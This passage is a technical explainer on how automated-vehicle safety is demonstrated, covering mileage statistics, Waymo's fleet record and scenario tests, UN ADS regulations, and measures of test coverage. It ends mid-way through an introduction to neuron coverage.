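In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many miles a fleet would need to support three claims with 95% confidence:

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fleet's rate is no higher than the human rate, if it has no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's rate is known to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
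| The fleet's rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row is the 3/n bound for clean records, with miles in place of episodes. In the second row, knowing a rate to within 20% takes about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 events, and human drivers cover 8.8 billion miles for every 96 deaths. The third row allows a fleet that really is safer an 80% chance of showing it. If H is the human rate and the fleet's rate is lower by a fraction A, the number of miles is

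n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (1 − A) / (A² × H).

For deaths and A = 0.2, this gives 11.3 billion miles, which a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show their vehicles to be safe by test-driving them before release. At the time, Google's 55 automated cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock recommended adding other methods, including simulation and scenario tests.

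Mileage alone can be enough to detect a large reduction in injuries, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths and large improvements are much easier to detect than small ones. By the same formula, a fleet that halved the injury rate would need about 16 million miles to demonstrate it, a tenth of the distance in the table.

### The record of a driverless fleet

Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By its own analysis, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance (about 182 instead of 1,023), and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death (about 3 instead of 58).

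The Waymo side of the comparison comes from crash reports that the company must file with the US road safety regulator. The human side takes more work. It starts with police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, and includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets, since Waymo has driven few miles on freeways. Three adjustments follow:

- Police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, so the benchmark adds an estimate of the missing ones.
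- Some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, so the benchmark weights each area by how much Waymo drives there.
- The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so the benchmark counts vehicles in crashes. Counting crashes would make the human rate look about 44% lower than it is.

The correction for unreported crashes accounts for only part of the reduction. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction would be about 74%. The figures for crashes in which an airbag inflated are not corrected this way, and they also show a reduction of 82%. The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

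The injury crash rate of human drivers varies between cities much more than Waymo's does. Waymo had between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in each of the five areas, while the human benchmark ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's largest reduction relative to the benchmark, 90% in San Francisco, is therefore due in large part to how often people crash there.

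Breaking the total down by type of crash gives developers more to work with:

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle's front hits another's rear | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

Front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48%, and they make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, such as those in which another driver hit a Waymo car from behind.

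None of this shows whether a new software version is safe. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, because splitting them would leave too little data for each. At the pooled rate, a new release that had driven 5 million miles would be expected to have three or four injury crashes. An evaluator using the usual 5% significance threshold would need to see at least eight to conclude that the rate had risen, but a release with double the pooled rate would have that many only about 36% of the time. The few extra crashes would also hardly change the pooled rate.

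The miles are also too few to compare deaths separately. Waymo uses the fleet record as a check after release and relies on other evidence, including scenario tests, to decide whether to release new software.

### From a sentence to a single run

A scenario describes a course of events in traffic, including the road, the other road users and their movements. Testers can use one to examine an emergency that a fleet might not encounter in millions of miles. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes scenarios at three levels of detail, using a scheme from the German project PEGASUS.

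The PEGASUS project developed ways to test automated highway driving in vehicles that may ask a human driver to take over. Highways have fewer kinds of maneuvers and interactions than city streets, so the project had fewer scenarios to define. Its successors, VVM and SET Level, work on choosing and simulating critical scenarios.

The three levels are easiest to see in one maneuver, a cut-in, with invented numbers:

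| Level | Description of the cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional | In slow highway traffic, a car in the next lane moves into the automated vehicle's lane just ahead of it. |
| Logical | Automated vehicle's speed 8–16 m/s; other car's speed 4–14 m/s; gap 3–30 m; other car's sideways speed 0.5–1.5 m/s |
| Concrete | Automated vehicle's speed 16 m/s; other car's speed 10 m/s; gap 12 m; other car's sideways speed 1 m/s |

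People can discuss a functional scenario without choosing numbers. A logical scenario lists the quantities that can vary and a range for each. Only a concrete scenario is specific enough to run and to repeat on the next software version.

The numbers decide how hard the test is. Suppose that the other car keeps a steady speed and the automated vehicle starts to brake after a delay of t seconds. If it is closing at Δv meters per second and the gap is g meters, it avoids a collision only by braking at

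a = Δv² / (2 × (g − Δv × t))

or harder. In the concrete scenario, Δv is 6 m/s. With a delay of 0.35 seconds, a gap of 12 meters requires braking at 1.8 m/s², which is gentle. A gap of 5.1 meters requires 6 m/s², an emergency stop. A gap of 3 meters requires 20 m/s², far beyond what an ordinary car can do. One functional scenario therefore contains easy, difficult and impossible tests, and "no collision" is a fair oracle for only some of them.

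Ten values for each of the four quantities make 10,000 concrete scenarios, and adding ten kinds of lighting and ten road slopes raises the total to a million. Engineers call this growth parameter explosion, and it means they have to choose which scenarios to run.

### Where the scenarios come from

Crash records show which conflicts have hurt people. The United States has national databases of fatal crashes and of samples of other police-reported crashes. These databases miss many minor crashes, and Kusano and colleagues note that the records contain little detail about the seconds before impact.

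Recordings from ordinary driving fill some of this gap. In naturalistic driving studies, cameras and sensors record volunteers' everyday trips, including near-crashes that don't appear in police reports. Developers also use dashcam footage and their own vehicles' recordings of surrounding traffic. These sources provide realistic speeds and distances as well as new situations.

Experts can add situations that nobody has recorded, either from knowledge of the vehicle's design or by systematically combining road users, maneuvers and road layouts. Scenarios can also come from traffic law and approval regulations, which set requirements for the vehicle. The vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to drive, then limits the list. If the ODD excludes roundabouts, the suite needs no roundabout scenarios.

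### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

Waymo used all of these sources to build a suite for its driverless taxis. The suite covers emergencies that another road user starts, such as a driver running a red light. It leaves out sensor failures, which the company examines by other methods, and conflicts that the automated vehicle starts.

Before launching in San Francisco and central Phoenix, the engineers began with the scenarios for Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix where the driverless service was already running. They then used data from cars with test drivers to find how the new areas differed. The new areas had eight to nine times as many pedestrians. Groups of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as likely in San Francisco, and people on scooters or skateboards passed close by at speed 17 times as often in the new areas.

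The engineers added scenarios to match. In one, a pedestrian suddenly leaves a crowd and steps in front of the car. In another, a scooter rider swerves out of a crosswalk while a parked pickup truck blocks the view. In a third, someone jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

Staff acted out many scenarios on a closed track while a vehicle recorded sensor data. They used mannequins where the risk to people was too high. The simulator replays these recordings to each new software version. Engineers can also change the other road users' positions or speeds in a recording to make a collision more likely. For scenes that are too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as those with light rail trains, the simulator generates the sensor data.

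#### The reference driver

The oracle compares the software with a simulated human driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". This driver is sober and always looking at the danger. Its response time follows a straight line,

T = a + b × r,

where r is how long the surprising event takes to unfold. Researchers fitted the line to recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road. Waymo adjusts a to make the standard stricter or more lenient, and uses a lower value, and so a faster reference driver, in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists.

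Once it responds, the model tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result. Real drivers have to choose one without knowing how the others would turn out, and they sometimes look away from the road, so no human population performs at this level. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

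#### The pass criterion

Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 groups by the type of conflict and the other road user involved. It also forms two larger groups, one for conflicts with vehicles and one for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. In every group, the software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the reference driver.

A collision counts as a serious-injury event if a statistical model estimates the chance of serious injury to be above a threshold. The threshold is 5% for crashes between vehicles, 1.5% for child pedestrians, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The collision count excludes collisions that involve only the rear of the automated vehicle or occur while it is stationary, but the injury count includes them.

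The engineers would learn nothing from a group of very easy or impossible scenarios, because the software and the reference driver would get the same results. To check for this, they make the reference driver respond faster or slower and test whether its failure rate changes significantly. If it doesn't, they add scenarios to that group. They do not weight scenarios by exposure, so the results do not estimate a crash rate.

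#### The results

The suite for San Francisco and Phoenix contained more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with pedestrians or cyclists. Kusano and colleagues report that the software met the criterion for both collisions and serious injuries. They do not publish the underlying collision counts, so readers cannot tell how narrowly it passed in any group.

Software can also pass a group without passing every scenario in it. In a group of average size, about 370 scenarios, the software would pass if it collided in 35 and the reference driver in 40, even if 15 of the software's collisions were in scenarios that the reference driver handled safely. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to require the software to outperform the reference driver in every scenario, partly because the reference driver always picks the best maneuver.

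One comparison between releases shows why the engineers also look at individual runs. In a group of scenarios with pedestrians crossing, a new version had more simulated collisions than the old one. The old version braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. The reference driver's results also changed, because the conflict unfolded differently, and the software still met the criterion. The engineers judged the new behavior more cautious and made no changes. They may well be right, but they overruled the worse score after seeing it.

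Engineers also checked the suite against test drives. When a test driver takes control, they can simulate what the vehicle would have done otherwise. They reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which another road user had started the conflict. The suite already covered 313 of them, but the other 106, or 25%, needed new scenarios. In 46 of these, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the suite had not included.

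### From fixed tests to a safety case

Some regulators have written scenarios directly into law. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, and its original version applied to highway driving at up to 60 km/h (37 mph). It requires the system to avoid a collision with a slower car that cuts in if the time to collision is more than

Δv / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

provided that the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. This is the braking formula above, with braking of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 6 m/s, the limit is 0.85 seconds, or 5.1 meters. The system must therefore avoid the collision in the concrete scenario with a 12-meter gap, but the rule does not demand the impossible at 3 meters.

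A rule this exact is practical for one maneuver on one type of road. The rules that a UN vehicle forum adopted in June 2026 are much broader. UN Regulation 185 covers automated cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles, for countries that recognize one another's vehicle approvals. Global technical regulation No. 26 sets related requirements for countries with other certification systems. According to the United Nations (2026), Regulation 185 will legally count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of 30 July 2026.

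The overall standard is that automated driving must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The proposal for the global regulation, *ADS* (2026) from the UN commission UNECE, requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads. They must also manage safety throughout the vehicle's life, monitor its performance after release, and submit a safety case.

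A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence such as scenario results, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. When the drafts came before the forum in March 2026, the drafting group's co-chair explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

The choice of scenarios depends on the operational design domain (ODD). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a working paper for the annexes titled "ODD-based Behavioural Competencies and Scenario Identification Approach", which links the two. A behavioral competency is something the vehicle must be able to do where it drives. For example, a city taxi might need to give way to pedestrians at a crossing, and the scenarios for testing this might include a child hidden behind a parked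 van.

UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers performance in normal, critical and failure situations. Waymo's collision avoidance suite would mainly provide evidence about the critical situations. Manufacturers may have some freedom in how they show that their vehicles match a competent driver. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposes that they explain their method, which could use a reference driver, as Waymo does, or rules about behavior.

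There is a good case for this flexibility. A delivery truck on a Texas highway and a taxi in central Tokyo need different tests, and no regulator could list all of them in advance. A fixed list would also provide little evidence about situations it omitted. But flexibility also lets manufacturers choose much of the evidence themselves, and two approval authorities could judge similar evidence differently. China's representative told the drafting body that China's regulation would add more detailed provisions.

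A British paper, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs in October 2026, found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching assessment, and assessments with no matching requirement. Japan has asked for a discussion of vehicles driven entirely by a single neural network, because investigators may be unable to work out why such a system made a decision. Assessors can still use scenario tests to examine the system's behavior, but a safety case would include less about the reasons for that behavior.

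### What each kind of evidence reveals

The fleet record includes events that Waymo's scenarios leave out. If a car brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian and an uninvolved driver then hits it from behind, the crash counts toward the fleet's total. The collision avoidance tests do not estimate this risk, because that would require predicting how other drivers react. The fleet record also includes conflicts the automated vehicle starts and situations no engineer thought of.

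Scenario tests produce results before release, within several weeks of choosing a candidate version. They also include dangerous events that rarely appear in the fleet record, and when the software fails, engineers can rerun the event to look for the cause.

The two methods use different human standards, so passing one does not imply passing the other. The fleet benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a vehicle could have far fewer crashes than this population and still do worse than a sober, attentive person in some emergencies. Waymo cannot compare its fleet with attentive drivers alone, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while attentive.

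Scenario results also depend on the simulator. Before each new driverless launch, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software. It requires that the simulator produce at least as many collisions as the track and that, in most runs, the simulated car be level with or ahead of the real one at each moment, so that it has less room to stop. Kusano and colleagues conclude that the simulator is conservative, meaning it tends to overstate collisions.

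The track tests provide useful evidence, but they cover a small and unusual part of the suite. They use soft mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists that the car can hit without harm, so they do not check simulated crashes between vehicles, which make up about half the scenarios. Waymo also compares the track and simulation results itself. Repeating the whole evaluation about ten times on the same software usually changed the scores by less than 1.5% of the scenarios in a group, but a simulator can produce consistent results that are wrong.

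UN rules may bring more scrutiny of this step. An amendment proposed in June 2026, also titled *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of each of their simulation tools. It also includes provisions for track tests to confirm the results.

Waymo's low crash rate in cities where its software passed the suite is weak evidence that the suite is a good test, because software that had passed a much easier suite might have driven just as well. Comparing scenario scores with later crash rates across many releases would be a stronger check, but few releases are likely to drive far enough to give a precise crash rate.

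Near misses are more common than crashes, so they could allow that comparison sooner. GlobalAutoRegs describes a European Commission study of warning signs in recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers would still have to show that software with fewer of these warning signs later has fewer crashes.

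## Coverage of situations

Waymo's engineers found gaps in their suite by checking it against test drives. Developers would prefer to estimate the gaps before a car encounters one on the road. *STADA* (2026), a paper on testing automated vehicles, calls this the test adequacy problem. Testers usually approach it by measuring coverage, the share of some defined space that a suite has examined.

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) follows earlier work on testing robots in asking for a coverage measure expressed as a percentage that can reach 100% in practice. Miles driven can't provide this because they have no upper limit. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) notes that a large mileage can also mislead if most of it repeats the same quiet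 highways.

### Lines of code

Programmers have long measured coverage by how much of a program runs during its tests. Line coverage is the share of lines that ran. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occurred, counting the "yes" and the "no" of each decision separately. Path coverage is the share of complete routes through the program that the tests followed. A program with ten yes-or-no decisions in a row has 20 outcomes but 1,024 routes.

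Low code coverage is informative because a line that never ran could contain any error, but high coverage proves less. Suppose a date function checks whether today is the last day of the month and, if so, whether the month is December. Tests on 5 March, 30 April and 31 December run every line and make each check come out both true and false. These tests would still pass if the programmer forgot leap years, and coverage would not reveal the omission because it measures only code that exists.

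Line coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. A typical network runs on a short piece of code that multiplies the input by stored numbers, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. Almost any input runs all of this code, so one photograph can give 100% line coverage, even if the stored numbers are random. Neelofar and Aleti (2022), in *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*, reject code coverage for automated vehicles because training data shapes much of the system's logic. Code coverage still suits the hand-written code around a network. For the network itself, testers can measure activity among its internal units or the situations in which they have tried it.

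### Filled cells

The simplest measure of situation coverage is the share of cells in a capability matrix that contain a test. In the CheckList results for vocabulary, names and negation in Google's sentiment system, six of the nine cells had tests, or 67%. An empty cell prompts the developer to write a test or explain why none makes sense. But a cell counts as full whether it has one test sentence or five hundred, so the negation cell would count even if none of its sentences contained "can't say I".

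De Gelder and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring n examples in each cell. Their rows are tags, such as "truck" or "slower vehicle", and their columns are categories of scenario, such as a cut-in. If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, then

tag coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories).

The minimum prevents a crowded cell from making up for an empty one. The researchers applied the measure to more than 200,000 scenarios from drone recordings of German motorways, using 18 tags and 10 categories. Of the 180 cells, the one with the fewest scenarios held 12, so coverage was 100% for n = 10. For n = 100, that cell received 12% of full credit.

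### Volume and bins

Cells work for categories, but speeds and distances vary continuously. A logical scenario gives each quantity a range, and together the ranges define a region. Zhao and colleagues calculate the region's volume, V, by multiplying the widths of all the ranges, then multiplying by the number of combinations of any discrete settings, such as road type. Coverage is the volume examined divided by V.

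A single test is a point with no volume, so the tester has to decide how far its result extends. If the result holds for a distance wᵢ on either side in each dimension, one test accounts for a volume

V₀ = 2w₁ × 2w₂ × … × 2w_N,

and full coverage takes at least V / V₀ tests.

In the cut-in example, the ranges were 8 m/s and 10 m/s wide for the two cars' speeds, 27 meters for the gap and 1 m/s for the sideways speed, so V = 2,160. With tolerances of ±0.5 m/s for the two cars' speeds, ±0.5 meters for the gap and ±0.05 m/s for the sideways speed, V₀ = 0.1, and full coverage takes 21,600 tests. Halving every tolerance raises the number to 345,600.

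The tolerance rests on the assumption that a car that brakes in time with a gap of 12 meters would also do so at 11.5 or 12.5. A learned policy may respond very differently to two similar inputs, and the volume calculation does not check for this. It also weights every part of the region equally, including cut-ins so close that no car could stop.

A coarser version of the same idea is to divide each parameter's range into bins and report the share of bins that contain a test. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides five parameters this way and weights combinations by their importance for safety. If the tester considers each parameter separately, four tests can fill all 20 bins of five parameters with four bins each, because every test fills one bin per parameter.

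Testers also have to count what happened in a test rather than what they requested. In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied simulators in which a generative model produces the traffic. A request for a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night might produce a daytime scene with only vehicles. In their main experiment, 304 of 360 requests were fully met and the other 56 only partly. The researchers also excluded duplicates and simulator glitches before calculating coverage.

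Neelofar and Aleti measured the coverage of two existing kinds of test suite. One had 28,946 simulated scenarios for Baidu's Apollo driving software, which they described with 61 features. They kept the ten features that best separated safe outcomes from unsafe ones and projected the scenarios onto a flat map. The tests densely filled an area of 29.84, and a boundary around all the combinations of features that seemed possible enclosed 91.28, so coverage was 32.69%. The other suite had computer-generated roads for testing a lane-keeping system. They kept three of its 15 features, and the tests covered 18.40 out of 36.79, or 50.01%.

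The two maps have different dimensions, so these percentages do not show that the lane-keeping tests were more thorough. Flattening ten dimensions into two also puts very different scenarios at the same point, so an area that looks covered may still contain untested scenarios. Rain, fog and time of day were among the 61 features but not the final ten, so the map would not show a gap if nobody had tested in fog. Neelofar and Aleti recommend adding tests where failures are already common rather than filling the whole map.

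### Pairs of values

Some faults appear only when two conditions occur together. Combinatorial testing is designed to find them with a covering array, a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for every set of t parameters. When t = 2, this is called pairwise coverage.

In an invented example, someone enters the road in front of an automated car. The scenario has five parameters with four values each, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. There are 10 ways to choose two parameters and 16 pairs of values for each choice, or 160 pairs in all. Each test contains 10 pairs, so covering all 160 takes at least 16 tests. These 16 are enough:

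| Test | Weather | Light | Road user | Hidden behind | Car's speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Day | Adult | Nothing | 20 |
| 2 | Clear | Dusk | Child | Van | 50 |
| 3 | Clear | Lit night | Cyclist | Bus | 30 |
| 4 | Clear | Unlit night | Scooter rider | Car | 40 |
| 5 | Rain | Day | Child | Car | 30 |
| 6 | Rain | Dusk | Adult | Bus | 40 |
| 7 | Rain | Lit night | Scooter rider | Van | 20 |
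| 8 | Rain | Unlit night | Cyclist | Nothing | 50 |
| 9 | Fog | Day | Cyclist | Van | 40 |
| 10 | Fog | Dusk | Scooter rider | Nothing | 30 |
| 11 | Fog | Lit night | Adult | Car | 50 |
| 12 | Fog | Unlit night | Child | Bus | 20 |
| 13 | Snow | Day | Scooter rider | Bus | 50 |
| 14 | Snow | Dusk | Cyclist | Car | 20 |
| 15 | Snow | Lit night | Child | Nothing | 40 |
| 16 | Snow | Unlit night | Adult | Van | 30 |

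Suppose the car fails to detect a child in the rain on an unlit night but handles every other combination. Test 5 has a child in the rain, test 8 has rain on an unlit night, and test 12 has a child on an unlit night. No test has all three, so the car passes a suite with 100% pairwise coverage, although it would fail in 16 of the 1,024 combinations.

The 16 tests would miss most faults that need three particular values together, because they include only 160 of the 640 possible triples. Including all 640 takes 64 tests, and even those could miss a fault that needs four values together.

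According to *TestifAI* (2026), combinatorial testing assumes that most failures involve only a few factors. That assumption is doubtful for driving. Neelofar and Aleti cite a study by Kluck and colleagues in which scenarios with a high chance of a crash involved at least four parameters together. This is plausible even for a simple fault, because two road users collide only if their positions and speeds bring them to the same place at the same time.

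Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, ran every combination of alterations to check how much a pairwise suite misses. They asked four small open models 1,500 questions about images. They altered the images in five ways, such as blurring, and the wording in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths, which gave 400 combinations per question. In one case, a slight blur and a mild text error each left the answer correct, but together they changed it from "Black" to "Brown".

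For the two Qwen models, 26% to 29% of the questions that passed under each change alone failed under at least one combination of changes. A pairwise suite of 25 tests found only 53% to 57% of these vulnerable questions. Using 25 tests on the strongest changes found 65% to 68%, and choosing the 25 by an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. Spreading the tests evenly was inefficient because the failures clustered in certain combinations. Failures were also rare, at fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on those questions, so a question could count as vulnerable because of one or two combinations out of 400.

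Tests that are better at creating conflicts can cover fewer situations. In *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025), simulated pedestrians with more decision-making ability stepped into a car's path more often. When there were few pedestrians, these tests covered fewer situations than tests with simpler pedestrians, because each run stopped as soon as a pedestrian created an avoidable conflict.

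### Trees and graphs

A list of independent parameters also allows combinations that make no sense, such as a lane change on a road with one lane. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) avoids many of these by arranging features in a tree, where "lane change" is available only below "multi-lane road". Each branching point has a rule for how many of its options a scenario can include. A scenario must have exactly one type of road, for example, but may have any combination of oncoming traffic, a pedestrian crossing, a vehicle ahead and overtaking.

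The number of scenario classes below a branching point q is

|q| = Σ Π |q′|.

The sum runs over every permitted selection of branches, and the product multiplies the number of classes below each branch q′ in that selection. A feature with nothing below it counts as 1, so the four optional features give 2⁴ = 16 classes. Coverage is the number of classes that appear in the recordings divided by the number that the tree allows.

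Schallau and colleagues simulated city traffic and treated each vehicle in turn as the one under test. They cut the resulting 1,104 hours of driving into 113,767 segments, each with one junction or stretch of road. A small tree of road features reached 100% coverage after 12,233 segments. The full tree, which adds weather, time of day and other road users, reached only 26% after all 113,767 segments.

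In the full tree, 3,702 classes never appeared. Some may be impossible, since the tree excludes only the contradictions its designers specified. To make the gaps easier to understand, the researchers looked for pairs of features that never occurred together, such as overtaking and a red light, or a stop sign and heavy traffic. Judging whether such a pair is possible is much easier for a tester than reading through thousands of missing classes.

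A tree is an awkward way to describe how six vehicles are positioned around one another, though it can include the presence of a vehicle ahead. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) represents each road user as a node in a graph. Connections between nodes show that one vehicle is following another, driving in a neighboring lane or approaching from the opposite direction. The researchers defined 18 patterns of two to five road users and searched for them in 17,000 real scenes and 2,050 simulated ones. A scene contains a pattern if some of its road users have the relations the pattern specifies, regardless of who else is present.

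The patterns covered 62% of the nodes, which represent road users. The search also exposed gaps in the simulation. Cut-outs at intersections, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane, appeared in 8.2% of real scenes but only 0.3% of simulated ones. The patterns describe single moments and do not include weather, so they would not reveal a lack of rainy scenes.

Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to place similar graphs close together, so that a tester can look for real scenes with no simulated scene nearby. The tester doesn't have to write patterns, but the network can compare only the features included in the graphs.

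### Exposure and the untested remainder

Most of these measures give a rare situation the same weight as a common one. In one of Schallau and colleagues' smaller trees, 15 classes accounted for 85,120 of the 113,767 segments. A suite limited to those 15 would cover about 4% of the possible classes but 75% of what the simulated cars encountered. The second percentage is the relevant one for estimating how often a policy will fail in use.

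Let e be the share of exposure that belongs to tested situations, f_T the failure rate in those situations, and f_U the unknown failure rate in the rest. The total failure rate is then

F = e × f_T + (1 − e) × f_U.

Suppose the tests cover 98% of exposure, with a failure rate of 0.01%. The tested situations contribute 0.98 × 0.01%, or just under 0.01%, to the overall failure rate. In the untested 2%, the policy could fail anywhere from never to always, which adds between 0% and 2%. The overall failure rate is therefore between about 0.01% and 2.01%, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the untested share.

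Improving the policy in the tested situations hardly changes the upper limit. If the developers reduced f_T to a tenth of its value, the limit would fall from 2.01% to 2.00%. Extending the tests to 99% of exposure would lower the limit from 2.01% to 1.01%.

A policy is unlikely to fail in every untested situation. If the developers have good reason to think that it fails in at most 1% of them, the total is at most 0.03%. But they cannot get that 1% from the suite's results, because the suite contains no tests of those situations.

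Estimating f_T also takes many runs. By the 3/n bound, showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, with situations in the same proportions as in real use, so one passed test in each class would not be enough. The untested 2% could also include most of the serious injuries.

### Dimensions nobody chose

All these percentages depend on which dimensions someone chose. Suppose the car in the pairwise example passes all 1,024 combinations, and the developer then remembers that every test had a clean camera lens. Adding lens condition as a sixth parameter with four values raises the total to 4,096 combinations. Coverage drops from 100% to 25%, although neither the car nor the tests have changed.

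Using broad categories can just as easily raise the coverage figure. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two categories, driving on a motorway and driving on any other road, would cover every moment of every journey. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), industry practitioners who test automated vehicles named defining coverage targets and judging what coverage is achievable as key challenges.

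The objection is correct, and no choice of formula removes it. But testers can look for evidence that their dimensions are incomplete. One method is to search recordings for moments that no category describes. De Gelder and colleagues define

time coverage = Σ min(n, M(t)) / (n × number of moments),

where M(t) is the number of scenarios under way at moment t and the sum runs over all the recorded moments. On the motorway data, with n = 1, their ten categories covered about 75% of the time. In the remaining quarter, there was no other vehicle nearby or none that fitted a category. Adding one category, for a car with no vehicle ahead of it, raised coverage to 100%.

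They also measured actor coverage, the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario. A stricter version measures the share of time each nearby vehicle spends playing such a part. Among vehicles ahead in the same lane, actor coverage was complete within 10 meters but not within 15. The categories had left out the second vehicle ahead, which can be very close in a traffic jam.

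Both gaps were easy to overlook and easy to fix. But the drones recorded only the paths of cars and trucks, so their recordings could not have revealed the importance of a dirty lens or worn lane markings.

Testers can also estimate from road data how often new kinds of situation still appear. They can use the Good–Turing estimate, which comes from the problem of counting species. If n₁ kinds have appeared exactly once in n observations, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is about n₁ / n. This is because an observation picked at random from the n has probability n₁ / n of being the only one of its kind, and so of being new to someone who had only the others.

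If a developer has recorded 10,000 encounters and 200 kinds appear exactly once, about 2% of future encounters will be of kinds missing from the recordings. A suite that tests every recorded kind then covers about 98% of future encounters, and a developer might arrive at the figure used above this way. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) cites a bound on the error of this estimate, which implies a typical error of at most about 1/√n for n recorded encounters. That is one percentage point here, so the untested share could easily be 1% or 3%.

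The estimate assumes that future driving resembles the recordings, so ten thousand encounters in Phoenix are little help in judging how a policy will drive in snow. Predicting further ahead is also unreliable. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that a related formula, which predicts how many new kinds will turn up, works well until the amount of data has doubled but can become unstable after that.

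The kinds also still depend on the chosen dimensions. These leave out the state of the lens, so two encounters that differ only in that respect count as the same kind. This part of the objection is harder to answer with a formula, but people can help by reviewing encounters and noting anything the scheme cannot describe, much as Waymo's engineers did with simulated collisions. How often reviewers find such omissions is evidence about the scheme as well as the situations within it.

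For continuous quantities, Glasmacher, Schuldes and colleagues (2023), in *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently*, estimate completeness from the way coverage grows. They draw a small ellipse around each recorded scenario and measure the total area that the ellipses cover, counting overlaps only once. As they add x scenarios, the area follows a curve of the form

V(x) = a × (1 − e^(−b × xᶜ)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and a is the level at which the curve flattens out. The current area divided by a gives the estimated completeness. For 13,599 pairs of speeds, at which road users entered and left a scene, the result was 81.52%.

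Cui and colleagues propose a similar rule for deciding when to stop testing. Testers may stop when recent runs add little coverage and few new kinds of failure, as long as the estimated failure rate is precise enough and no required bins are empty. Coverage or the number of known failure types can also level off because the source of scenarios has run out of variety, as would eventually happen with a simulator that has only three maps.

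Recording errors can have the opposite effect. When Glasmacher and colleagues used a larger collection of about 1.6 million trajectories, the curve did not settle, because rare invalid scenarios kept adding new area. The Good–Turing estimate has the same weakness, since it counts an impossible maneuver created by a tracking error as a kind of situation seen only once. Someone has to check the rarest cases by hand before counting them as gaps in the suite.

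## Coverage inside the network and of planted faults

People choose the dimensions of every measure of situation coverage, and they may forget something as simple as a dirty lens. Testers can rely less on this choice by recording which parts of the policy's network a suite activates, or by planting faults in the policy and counting how many the suite detects. Either measure is useful only if suites with higher coverage find more of the failures that matter than other suites of the same size. The sizes have to match because adding tests tends to raise both coverage and the number of failures found.

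### Neuron coverage

Each layer of a neural network consists of small units called neurons, and each neuron produces one output. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, count a neuron as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold. They define

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test activates / all neurons.

This invented network has two inputs, x and y, and four neurons:

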